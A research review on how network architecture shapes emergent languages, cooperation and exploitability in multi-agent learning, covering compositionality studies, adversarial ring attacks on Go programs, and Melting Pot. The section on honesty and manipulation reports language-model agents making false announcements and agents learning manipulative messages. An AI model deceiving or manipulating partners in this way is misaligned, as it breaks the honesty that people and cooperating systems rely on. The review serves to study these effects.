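A full game mixes the speaker's biases with the listener's and with chance. Perkins (2021), in *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, isolated the speaker by training it to produce artificial languages written in advance. The objects had five attributes with ten values each, and the messages had 20 symbols. In the plain language, each attribute value has a four-symbol word and a message is five words in a row. Perkins then disguised this language in several ways:

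- *Fixed reordering* rearranges the 20 symbols in the same way in every message.
- *Mixing* applies one fixed linear transformation to the whole message.
- *Running sum* treats symbols as numbers and adds each one to the total so far, starting again from zero after the highest symbol.
- *Movable words* keeps the words whole but changes their order depending on the last attribute.

The table gives the training time each network needed, as a multiple of its time for the plain language.

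| Speaker's network (two layers) | Fixed reordering | Mixing | Running sum | Movable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 1.0 | 2.1 | Over 20 | 7.0 |
| LSTM | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Transformer | 1.1 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

All three took more than 20 times as long on a language of random messages, so they were using structure in most of the disguised languages. Yet all the disguised languages except the one with fixed reordering scored low on standard measures of compositionality, including topographic similarity. A language with a low score may therefore still have structure that the network can use but the measure does not detect.

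People and the feedforward network had different strengths. Perkins asked online volunteers to learn codes for coloured shapes, built from abbreviated English words, then tested the volunteers on three unseen combinations. They got about 70 per cent right with movable words, 20 per cent with fixed reordering and under 5 per cent with the other two codes. For the feedforward network, movable words were hard to learn and fixed reordering was trivial.

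Perkins also made two of the networks ten times as wide and concluded that size did not explain the differences. This is convincing for the feedforward network, which still took more than 20 times as long on the running sum, but less so for the smaller gap between LSTMs and transformers. The one-layer transformer took 10 on that task and the one-layer LSTM took 7, but widening the LSTM cut its time to 2.7, a bigger change than the original gap between the two.

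In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) tested networks alone and then in the game. They suspected that earlier studies, in which agents handled new objects well without a compositional language, had used tests that were too easy. Their objects were pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Zero appeared in only three training pairs, and the hard test consisted of the other 196 pairs containing zero.

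They compared the recurrent networks from one of those earlier studies, *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), with recurrent networks that had a modified form of attention. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

| | Earlier networks | Networks with modified attention |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker alone, hard test | 83% | 99% |
| Listener alone, hard test | 44% | 100% |
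| Full game, ordinary unseen pairs | 91% | 98% |
| Full game, hard test | 0% | 42% |
| Topographic similarity in the game | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The 42 per cent is an average of very different runs. Some pairs of agents could communicate a zero in either position and scored close to 100 per cent, some could do so in only one and scored close to 50, and the rest failed.

The earlier listener did poorly partly because it was too large. When Auersperger and Pecina cut its hidden layer from 500 units to 100, the listener's score on its own rose from 44 to 81 per cent. In the full game, though, smaller versions of the earlier networks never matched the new ones, even on ordinary pairs.

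No run with low topographic similarity did well on the hard test, and Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for generalising. The design doesn't quite establish this, because the new network may have caused both the high topographic similarity and the generalisation. The choice of measure also matters, because the earlier networks scored higher than the new one, 0.67 against 0.11, on a measure of whether a symbol keeps its meaning wherever it appears in a message.

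### Attention and other structure in the network

The new networks differed from the old in several ways. *Emergent Communication with Attention* (Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky, 2023) made a cleaner comparison by giving both kinds of agent the same modules and the same number of weights. The speaker saw a picture of two items of clothing, such as a T-shirt and a sneaker, and described it with two symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The listener chose among 15 candidates. The agents trained on 30 of the 45 possible pairs of items and were tested on the other 15.

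In experiments by Ri and colleagues, agents without attention averaged the features of all parts of the picture into one list of numbers, while agents with attention kept the parts separate and could focus on a different one for each symbol. When both players had attention, they generalised better and had more compositional languages, whether they were built from LSTMs or transformers. Giving attention to only one player didn't always help, and with LSTMs it didn't raise topographic similarity.

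The attention agents also learned the training task better, but this does not seem to fully explain their advantage. Among pairs with similar training accuracy, around 75 per cent, those with attention still had higher generalisation and compositionality scores. The reported scores come from the ten agents in each setting that generalised best, so they reflect each network's best performance more than its typical performance. The items were also well separated in the pictures, which suits attention, and the result might be weaker for features that share a location, such as colour and shape.

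Attention weights indicated what many of the symbols meant. Some symbols always matched one item, while others covered a group of similar-looking items, such as sandals, sneakers and boots. A few matched nothing in particular, and these were failures of learning. In a harder test with 45 candidates, one pair of agents succeeded 45.3 per cent of the time overall but only 27.7 per cent when the message contained one of these unmatched symbols.

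Structure in the speaker's input network has a similar effect. *Structural Inductive Biases in Emergent Communication* (2020) compared speakers that processed objects as graphs, sequences or unordered collections of words. The speakers that used graphs produced the most compositional languages and generalised best.

### Noise, new learners and the listener's outputs

Noise, as well as architecture, can shape an invented language. Kuciński and colleagues studied noise that replaces some symbols with others on their way to the listener. In the compositional code above, one wrong symbol makes the listener get one feature wrong. In the scrambled code it can make the listener get two wrong, since turning *aa* into *ba* changes a red square into a green circle. They prove that, under idealised conditions, if training penalises each wrong feature and the noise isn't too strong, the best codes are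 exactly the compositional ones.

In their main experiment, a convolutional speaker looked at pictures of objects with four shapes and four colours and sent two symbols. They ran 100 seeds at each noise level. Average topographic similarity rose from 0.79 without noise to 0.87 when noise affected a tenth of the symbols, and fell at higher noise levels. Noise still helped after modest changes to the network. The best score was 0.86 when the speaker had twice as many filters, and noise gave a similar improvement when the listener had an extra layer.

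Even without noise, the score of 0.79 was far above the average of at most 0.2 expected for a random code. Kuciński and colleagues attribute much of this to the listener's two separate outputs, one for colour and one for shape, which they call the strongest bias they studied. To test this, they randomly regrouped the 16 combinations of colour and shape into two invented features and trained the outputs on those. The agents' languages became compositional for the invented features instead of colour and shape. This suggests that having two outputs favours a two-part code, while the training labels determine what the parts mean.

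Periodically resetting agents' weights, to imitate a new generation, also leads to compositional languages, according to the review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024). New learners have to pick up the language quickly, and a compositional language gives them less to learn. To name every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, a compositional language needs 200 words (one for each number in each position), while a language of arbitrary names needs 10,000. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, new listeners mostly learned the more compositional languages faster. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, combined training over successive generations with pressures towards short and informative messages, and reported higher topographic similarity than earlier methods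 on two sets of images.

Ri and colleagues also cite studies that improved compositionality by training a population of agents or by balancing how fast the speaker and listener learn. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) searched over hundreds of settings and measured how much training on the invented language helped a language model learn human ones. The learning rate mattered most. Larger networks and vocabularies of around 10,000 symbols also did better, although most earlier studies had used fewer than 100 symbols. In follow-up tests, a two-layer LSTM did best.

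None of these studies compared several architectures with and without generational turnover, or across population sizes, so we can't rank architecture against the other causes. The best evidence that architecture has its own effect comes from Ri and colleagues, who held the game, the training method and the number of weights fixed. In Auersperger and Pecina's full game, changing the network raised accuracy on the hard test from 0 to 42 per cent, although the training did not reward a compositional language.

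### Languages shaped by language models

Recent work uses language models, which learn a code in context. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared 15 human pairs, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B copies, and 15 human-model pairs. All pairs began with random labels such as "watopo" for objects that varied in shape, colour and number, then used and changed the labels over four rounds of a speaker-listener game.

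Pairs of people improved from 52 per cent success in the first round to 80 per cent in the last. Mixed pairs reached 66 per cent, and 9 of the 15 people in them believed their partner was human. In the final test, 84 per cent of human pairs' labels were unique, compared with 62 per cent for pairs of models, whose labels were also longer. The languages of mixed pairs were closer to the human ones, so the models seem to have adapted more than the people. In all three conditions, pairs whose languages had higher topographic similarity communicated better.

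This comparison can't isolate architecture, because a person and a language model differ in nearly everything. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) used one model, GPT-5.4 mini, and varied only the memory around it. Two copies played 200 rounds with eight objects, with four candidates to choose from in each round. Every agent saw the last 20 rounds, and most also had another store of information. The table gives results for the last 50 rounds with 27 possible messages, averaged over three runs.

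| Additional memory | Success | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared table of messages that had worked | 83% | 0.00 |
| None | 66% | 0.35 |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 65% | 0.00 |
| Private list with ten slots | 53% | 0.18 |
| Private list plus a general note | 46% | 0.12 |

The most successful pairs used a plain lookup table with no compositional structure. The pairs with no extra memory had the most structured language, although the scores varied widely between runs. This resembles Kottur and colleagues' result. These agents also gave most objects the same usual message as another object, and relied on the four candidates to resolve the ambiguity.

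The notebook made no difference here, but it did with other sets of messages. With 25 messages of two symbols each, agents with a notebook succeeded 87 per cent of the time and agents without one 75 per cent. With only eight messages, one per object, both averaged 54 per cent over eight runs. Two objects that shared a message early on usually kept sharing it, probably because there was no spare message for either. Talebirad and colleagues conclude that memory matters more than the number of messages, but in their results the value of a notebook depends on the messages available. As with Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agents, the memory was outside the network, so these effects come from what the network could read, not from its layers.

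### Honesty and manipulation

As in hint-guess, the speaker and listener in these games share the same reward, so a more compositional language does not show that an agent is more cooperative. A speaker can lie in either kind of code. If it gained when the listener picked the wrong object, it could send *ab* for a red square without changing what its symbols mean. The speaker's social disposition is a matter of when it chooses to mislead, and measuring it requires a game in which misleading sometimes increases the speaker's reward.

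A compositional code might still affect how agents lie. A speaker using one could misreport an object's colour while being truthful about its shape, and a listener that checked only shapes would keep trusting the speaker. This is speculation, since the experiments above gave the speaker no reason to lie.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses a 1988 paper's definition of deception as false communication that benefits the communicator. It notes that earlier multi-agent studies of deception mainly examined the effect of changing rewards. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is an example. Its agents exchanged messages through a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbours, and self-interested agents learned to send messages that manipulated the others for their own benefit. The experiment used the same architecture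 with several reward functions, so it shows how self-interest affects communication within that network but doesn't test whether agents would communicate more honestly in a different one.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) comes closest to testing memory. Language-model agents in a game about sustaining a shared environment announced their next move and then acted. Their announcements were false 44 per cent of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65 per cent of the time when they did. Giving the agents a memory of their neighbours, which again changed only what the model could read, left these rates largely unchanged. Agents rarely betrayed a peaceful promise, doing so in at most about 2 per cent of announcements. Some of the false announcements may also have been changes of plan, which wouldn't count as deception under the 1988 definition.

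No published experiment appears to compare the honesty of agents with different network architectures. Ri and colleagues' agents would be a good starting point, because the versions with and without attention have the same number of weights. Researchers could give the speaker extra reward whenever the listener chose a particular item, whether or not it was correct, and count how often each kind of speaker sent a misleading message. They would first need to match the speaker-listener pairs on how well they communicate when their interests agree, since a speaker with a poor code will mislead its listener by accident.

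## Convolution and vulnerability to exploitation

Agents can exploit another agent that trusts them too readily or whose network misjudges the situation. Researchers have studied such misjudgments most closely in the board game Go, where programs stronger than any human lose to a much weaker program that exploits a flaw in how they evaluate the board.

An agent's exploitability is how far its results against the opponent best able to beat it fall below what perfect play would guarantee. Researchers can't test every opponent, so they train one, called an adversary, specifically to beat the agent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the adversary's success gives a lower bound on exploitability. If players take each colour equally often, perfect play in Go wins at least half the games. An agent that loses 97 per cent of its games to an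 adversary is therefore exploitable by at least 47 percentage points, and a better adversary might show that the true figure is higher.

### Rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures the whole group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A group's safety can therefore depend on empty points on opposite sides of the board.

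An earlier team that included Tseng trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. A human player would capture the small group inside. KataGo's 2022 network lost 97 per cent of games this way at 4,096 visits, or roughly that many positions examined before each move. Yet the adversary plays ordinary Go so poorly that amateurs beat it.

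Other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, had the same weakness. They all used convolutional networks, which made convolution an obvious possible cause. A 3-by-3 filter reads one point and its eight neighbours. After n layers of such filters, an output can depend on points up to n steps away, so information needs 18 layers to cross a 19-by-19 board. A network built this way might recognise every part of a ring without detecting that the parts connect.

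Limited reach cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo's 2022 network had 40 blocks of layers. KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* that he had also added a way for the network to combine information from the whole board within a single layer. Wu suspects the network learns the wrong rule. In a forum post quoted by luigi in *Ars Technica article about go*, he compares the rule to walking along a group in every direction and counting liberties until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the walk keeps counting the same liberties.

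Suppose a ring with five liberties is in a race against an enemy group with seven. The first group to run out of liberties is captured, so the ring will lose unless its owner acts. A network that counts around the ring twice gets ten liberties and wrongly evaluates the ring as safe.

Convolution suits this rule because passing a count from each stone to its neighbours requires only local filters. Wu estimates that the rule also works on more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder one.

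### A Go program without convolution

Tseng and colleagues tested the suspicion by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them by attention. Each patch covered two by two points, and every layer could compare any part of the board with any other. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and trained the new network from scratch on games against itself.

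The 16-layer model was the first transformer-based Go program to reach professional level. At 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was just below the highest any human has achieved, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer was still vulnerable to the ring attack. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. That rate is low, but a program that loses to amateurs should have no chance against a professional-level player. After Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the transformer, the adversary won 78 per cent of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

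The researchers conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, but do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would remove it. A slightly deeper transformer probably would not remove it. If 16 layers were too few to take in the whole board, the transformer should have done better on small boards. But it also lost to the tuned adversary on 13-by-13 boards and misjudged a hand-built ring on an 11-by-11 board.

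Tseng and colleagues ran the cleanest test we found of whether a weakness comes from the architecture, partly because they included a control, a small convolutional network trained by the same procedure as the transformer. The adversary tuned against the transformer also beat the convolutional network. The two architectures therefore seem to share a flaw, because an adversary tuned to a flaw in only one of them should have done badly against the other.

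The experiment shows that the weakness can arise without convolution, though convolution may still contribute to it. The control network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, and Tseng and colleagues allow that transformers "may be marginally more robust". With only one training run of each kind, however, the difference could be due to chance.

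They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistake. Changing the training did not solve the problem either. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training games, and Tseng and colleagues separately trained a KataGo network over nine rounds, with attacker and defender taking turns to learn. In each case, a newly trained adversary found another version of the ring attack. The table gives training time in days on one V100 graphics processor, including the training of any earlier adversary that the final one started from.

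| Program | Program's training | Adversary's training | Visits | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, 2024, with ring positions in training | 41,511 | 3,671 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 28,296 | 7,337 | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2,632 | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the programs differ in strength and their adversaries differ in training. The transformer had about a fortieth of the training of the 2022 network, so its 78 per cent is not evidence that attention makes programs more vulnerable. More training might not have helped, though, because the transformer became vulnerable early on and its vulnerability showed no sign of falling as its play improved.

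### Mixed networks and newer programs

A network that combined convolution with attention did better against the original adversary than a purely convolutional one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ten-block networks, one wholly convolutional and the other with attention in three of its blocks. Each network played the adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4 per cent of games and the mixed one in 23.9 per cent. The mixed network was also much more accurate at judging which rings would survive.

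The apparent conflict with Tseng and colleagues may arise because Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. The pure transformer lost only 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, and its weakness became obvious only when the adversary could adapt. The mixed network may likewise still have the flaw, even if one particular adversary can no longer exploit it.

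Ju and colleagues' convolutional network also provides some evidence that self-play is not the sole cause. It was trained without self-play, on a million games between strong human players, and still lost most of the prepared positions. Large rings are rare in human games too. Their rarity in the training data, combined with a simple rule that works nearly everywhere else, would explain why all these networks failed.

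The order of a network's layers can matter as much as their type. Ju and colleagues tested several networks on a 9-by-9 board, each with four convolutional blocks, two attention blocks and the same number of weights. The best network, which had attention blocks in third and sixth place, won 60.8 per cent of games against a set of KataGo opponents. Moving the first attention block from third place to the front reduced the win rate to 43.9 per cent. A wholly convolutional network won 54.6 per cent. These figures measure playing strength, not exploitability, but they show that a network with attention can be stronger or weaker than a wholly convolutional one, depending on where its attention blocks are.

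KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play at about the same speed and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". It gives no results for rings, and no study turned up that trained an adversary against the new networks. In a podcast conversation adapted by Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to added examples, but that the underlying problem remains. There are too many combinations of ring size, liberties and neighbouring groups to cover, whereas people usually grasp the idea from a few examples.

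### Being exploitable and exploiting others

Go is a zero-sum game, in which one player's win is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. An adversary that traps KataGo's stones is only trying to win, as both players are supposed to. The Go results therefore don't show whether a convolutional agent or a transformer would betray a cooperative partner.

In a social dilemma, how easily an agent is exploited and how inclined it is to exploit others can vary independently. The table shows this using long-run average payoffs per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Any player can guarantee itself at least 0 in this game by always defecting.

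| Policy | Against its worst opponent | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 2 |
| Do the opposite of the partner's last move | −1 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat and unconditional defection are equally safe in the long run, but only unconditional defection exploits a cooperative partner. A policy that cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators is both exploitable and exploitative. A network change that makes agents harder to exploit could move them towards either tit-for-tat or unconditional defection, and measuring exploitability alone would not distinguish the two.

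The table also leaves out the kind of mistake KataGo makes, which is to misjudge a position and then respond sensibly given that misjudgment. All four policies have correct information about the partner's moves, and the exploitable ones lose because of how they respond. Extortion likewise works on an adaptive agent that represents its situation correctly and gives in because doing so increases its reward. In a social dilemma played on a map, an agent with a sound policy of reciprocity could fail as KataGo does if its network did not register that a partner was fencing it in or emptying a shared patch.

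Researchers could apply the method from Go here by freezing a trained agent, training a new partner to earn as much as possible from it, and checking whether the partner does best by cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent, which had convolutional networks, passed a test of this kind in Coins, so convolution did not prevent it from resisting exploitation, at least by one new partner.

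### Convolution in social dilemmas

Agents in social dilemmas often see the game as an image and process it with convolution first, though Leibo and colleagues used fully connected networks in Gathering. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) uses a typical design, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 64 units and an LSTM. The first convolutional layer applies its filters to separate blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the second combines 4-by-4 groups of these blocks.

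The worry about local filters applies less to such an agent than to a Go program. After only two convolutional layers, the agent's fully connected layers receive information from the entire view at once, whereas KataGo keeps a separate set of numbers for every point on the board through dozens of layers. But the agent may still lose track of a long connected pattern, because 64 units can hold little detail.

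The convolutional encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. Most researchers keep it fixed because they are studying something else. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the same two-layer encoder for every learning method tested on a predator-prey game, so the results cannot show what the encoder contributes.

The closest thing to a comparison of encoders comes from games in which all agents share one goal and so have no reason to exploit one another. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) compared convolutional encoders trained during the game with ResNet18, a pretrained image-recognition network whose weights were frozen. ResNet18 performed better and needed less computation. But it is also convolutional, so the experiment tests the effect of pretraining on images more than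 the effect of convolution.

No study found for this report trains agents on the same social dilemma with different visual encoders or fields of view and compares how they treat one another. The effect of convolution on cooperation is therefore unknown. Field of view could matter at least as much, because an agent cannot retaliate against theft it does not see, whatever its network.

The Go results suggest a test using two versions of a commons game with the same payoffs. In one, an agent could recognise overharvesting from a single bare square next to a partner. In the other, it would have to notice that a partner's fence, made of many separate pieces, had closed into a loop around the last good patch. If local filters matter, convolutional agents should reciprocate as well as attention-based agents in the first version and less well in the second. If the problem is instead that closed fences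 are rare in training, adding more of them should close most of the gap.

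## Separating the effect of architecture from skill, tuning and chance

Before attributing a difference in social behavior to architecture, experimenters have to rule out other causes. The agents may have differed in what they saw, how many weights they had, how long they trained, how well they were tuned, which learning rule they used or whom they played with. For example, an agent whose network does not detect a fence closing around the last good patch will not retaliate, and an experimenter who counts only retaliation may call it forgiving.

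### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Single-agent tasks show how much most of these factors matter, without the added effect of partners. In *RLBenchNet*, Smirnov and Gu (2025) trained seven kinds of network on nine tasks, all with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The networks were a feedforward network, an LSTM, a GRU, two transformers and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that carries a state from step to step but trains much faster than an LSTM. For each task, the networks had roughly the same number of weights.

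The best network depended on the task. In the video game Breakout, a feedforward network given the last four frames scored 373, and the better of the two transformers scored 209. In a maze that tests long memory, the transformers scored 0.88 and 0.93, and the newer Mamba scored 0.96. The LSTM, the GRU and the feedforward network scored near 0.5, no better than random exploration.

Such a comparison needs more than equal numbers of weights to be fair. Every network trained for the same number of steps on a given task, but the feedforward network ran about 3,540 steps per second and the LSTM about 600. Equal training time would have given the feedforward network almost six times as much experience as the LSTM. Smirnov and Gu mostly used the default settings of a public code library, and they say more thorough tuning could make the comparison fairer. Their code also let Mamba's memory leak from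 one episode into the next, which may explain some of Mamba's bad results.

Different architectures can need different settings, so using the same settings for all of them may favor some over others. In Hanabi, for example, feedforward agents needed a much higher entropy coefficient than LSTM agents to become compatible with one another. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each architecture, pick the best by reward, and measure cooperation in fresh runs. Picking settings by the cooperation they produce would bias the comparison.

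Whether a network helps at all can depend on the learning rule. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow*, added recurrence to two forms of deep Q-learning that play Atari video games. Scores improved for the stronger form but not for the weaker one, much as neural networks learned to reciprocate more reliably under POLA than under LOLA. Clark and colleagues also report that their recurrent design did 22.9 per cent better than a standard LSTM. But their design used 160 past frames and the LSTM only 20, because training the LSTM on a longer history would have taken more than 300 hours, so some of the advantage may come from the extra frames.

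In social games, what an agent learns also depends on its partners. If GRU agents trained together cooperate and transformers trained together defect, the transformers may be worse at learning to reciprocate, or they may be able to learn it but have partners that give them no reason to. Training both kinds of agent against the same frozen partners would distinguish these explanations.

### When skill looks like a disposition

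Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, put four agents in a world modelled on Minecraft. The agents gather materials, build tools and fend off monsters, with 22 possible achievements. Each agent sees only the 7 by 9 squares around it. LSTM agents reached more achievements than feedforward agents. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the limited view. Feedforward agents sometimes got stuck when objects surrounded them, while LSTM agents tried one way out after another. This is plausible because a feedforward agent that keeps seeing the same scene has the same chance of each action every time.

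Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the LSTM. The feedforward agents used separate networks for choosing actions and estimating rewards, while the LSTM agents used mostly the same layers for both tasks, and the layers differed in size. The error bars show variation across 50 starting worlds, not across separate training runs.

Ye and colleagues did not compare the two networks' social behaviour, but such a comparison could mistake better navigation for cooperation. In their main experiments, an agent that used a crafting table used somebody else's more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if it had picked among the four agents' tables at random. Agents may do this simply because they earn a reward only for their first table, so finding one is often easier than building another. An agent stuck among trees uses no tables and builds fewer for others to find.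 If LSTM agents shared more tables, it might therefore be only because they get around better.

Suppose two agents have the same disposition. In every 100 opportunities, each tries to clean a shared river 30 times and rob its neighbour 20 times, but one succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts and the other in 40 per cent.

| Per 100 opportunities | Attempts | Successes, skilled agent | Successes, clumsy agent |
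|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the river | 30 | 27 | 12 |
| Robbing the neighbour | 20 | 18 | 8 |

The clumsy agent looks both less helpful and less harmful, so a network that lowers both rates has probably changed the agent's skill. If the experimenters also test each agent on a version of the task that directly rewards cleaning or robbing, they can divide the observed rates by the success rates on that test to recover the 30 and the 20.

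Comparing only equally skilled agents can remove a real effect of architecture, because agents learn to attempt what they are good at. In Gathering and Wolfpack, for example, the proposed explanation for the effect of network size is that a larger network makes the harder behavior feasible. It is better to report both the overall difference between architectures and the difference at equal skill.

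### When inputs look like architecture

One of Smirnov and Gu's tasks is to balance a pole on a moving cart without being told how fast anything is moving. A perfect score is 500. The feedforward network scored 49 when it saw one frame and 459 when it saw four, and the LSTM scored 485. Showing the feedforward network three more frames closed 94 per cent of the gap, so most of the LSTM's tenfold advantage over the one-frame network did not require recurrence.

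In Son and colleagues' experiments with partner choice, cooperation also changed even though the hidden layers stayed the same. Agents that saw only one past move cooperated much less when they also received a code for their opponent's identity. One reason the researchers suggest is that a defector only has to learn to exploit the partner it has picked, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of the many agents that pick it.

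The extra inputs also make the network larger. With one past move and no code, the network that plays the game has 658 weights. Adding the code raises this to 818, and also showing ten past moves instead of one raises it to 1,394. Cooperation fell when the code was added and recovered when the network was also shown ten moves, so the number of weights is a poor explanation for either change.

Son and colleagues might also have wrongly concluded that a longer history makes agents less cooperative if they had stopped training at 50,000 rounds. Without the code, agents that saw one past move began to cooperate widely within 50,000 rounds, while those that saw five or ten took about 100,000 rounds to reach their peak. After 200,000 rounds, there was no significant difference.

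How partners are chosen affects cooperation even when the agents' network and inputs are fixed, since the same agents defected more on denser graphs. Son and colleagues argue that an agent with many neighbours rarely meets opponents with the same strategy several times in a row, which weakens the incentive to cooperate much as a lower discount factor would.

### When chance looks like architecture

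In another of Smirnov and Gu's tasks, DoorKey, the agent must find a key and open a door to reach its goal. Each network had eight training runs. For most networks, the average and spread almost exactly match what we would see if every run either solved the task, scoring about 0.97, or scored zero. The last column gives the number of solved runs that would produce the published figures.

| Network | Average score | Standard deviation | Implied solved runs |
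|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mamba | 0.85 | 0.34 | 7 of 8 |
| Gated Transformer-XL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 7 of 8 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.73 | 0.45 | 6 of 8 |
| Feedforward, one frame | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5 of 8 |
| LSTM | 0.49 | 0.52 | 4 of 8 |
| Feedforward, four frames | 0.48 | 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| GRU | 0.36 | 0.50 | 3 of 8 |

Smirnov and Gu find it surprising that the one-frame feedforward network beat the LSTM and the GRU, and suggest that the task needs little memory. If the reconstruction is right, the feedforward network solved five runs against four and three for the other two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even seven against three is weak evidence. Randomly splitting those 16 results into two groups of eight would produce a gap at least that large about 12 per cent of the time.

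Training runs in social games are especially prone to split between cooperation and defection, because agents that begin to cooperate give one another reasons to continue, and so do agents that begin to defect. Suppose two architectures have ten training runs each, and every run ends with agents cooperating either 95 or 5 per cent of the time. Architecture A reaches the higher rate in seven runs and architecture B in four. Their average cooperation rates are 68 and 41 per cent, although no run was close to either average. This gap is weak evidence that the architectures differ in how often they reach cooperation, because randomly shuffling the 20 results between them would produce a gap at least this large 37 per cent of the time.

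If the true rate of cooperation were 70 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, experimenters would need about 42 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To distinguish 70 per cent from 60 per cent, they would need about 360 runs of each. Playing more test games with each trained agent would not help, because it only measures the outcome of that one run more precisely. Outcomes also differed between runs in the hint-guess experiment, where agents learned one of two opposite conventions and the average cross-play score described neither group. Researchers should therefore plot every run and state how many ended in each outcome.

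### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a collection of test games from DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to test different agents in the same social games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced 21 games for 2 to 16 players and more than 80 test scenarios. In most scenarios, agents play a familiar game with unfamiliar partners, who are a minority of the players in some scenarios and the majority in others. In Clean Up, for example, one kind of unfamiliar partner cleans the river only if others are cleaning it.

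The paper compares three "agent architectures", A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, which differed mainly in how they learned. In the sense used here, their architectures were mostly the same, with convolutional networks and LSTMs of the same size, although OPRE also had a hierarchical policy and V-MPO a layer that rescaled its reward estimates. The three scored about equally in games with mixed motives, while V-MPO did better in competitive ones. Because their networks hardly differed, the similar scores don't show that social behaviour stays the same when the network changes. Each kind of agent also had only one training run per game.

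Changing the reward had clearer effects. Leibo and colleagues trained a second version of each agent that shared rewards with its group. In Clean Up, only these versions did significantly better than agents that acted at random. In the Stag Hunt, the reward-sharing versions of A3C and OPRE did about as well as the selfish versions when playing with their training partners, but much worse with unfamiliar partners. They had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them.

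No agent learned to play Melting Pot's two cooking games better than chance, even with its training partners, so a low score there is not evidence of unwillingness to help. *CoDreamer* (2024) tested agents that learn to predict how their world will change. They clearly outperformed PPO agents across four Melting Pot games, two of them variants of a cooking game, and did better still when they could communicate. But they differed from the PPO agents in both network and learning method, so the gains can't be attributed to architecture alone, and the study omitted the tests with unfamiliar partners.

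### The contests

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Melting Pot contest, which had far more varied agents. In the final, agents from 23 teams played four games in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game and no learned network. In a game about claiming territory, its agents opened with a fixed series of turns and shots so that they could recognise one another, much like the handshakes that Knight and colleagues' state machines evolved. Some other entries did use different networks, but no two of the entries that Trivedi and colleagues describe differ only in their networks. One combined a deep convolutional network and a GRU with hand-written strategies and a method for dividing up the group's total reward. It did badly in a berry-planting game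 partly because the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue.

In one cleaner comparison, the organisers shrank the agents' view from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11 to speed up training, and found no significant difference in performance. Fine visual detail therefore seems to have mattered little to scores in these four games, though the organisers do not report whether the change affected how the agents treated one another.

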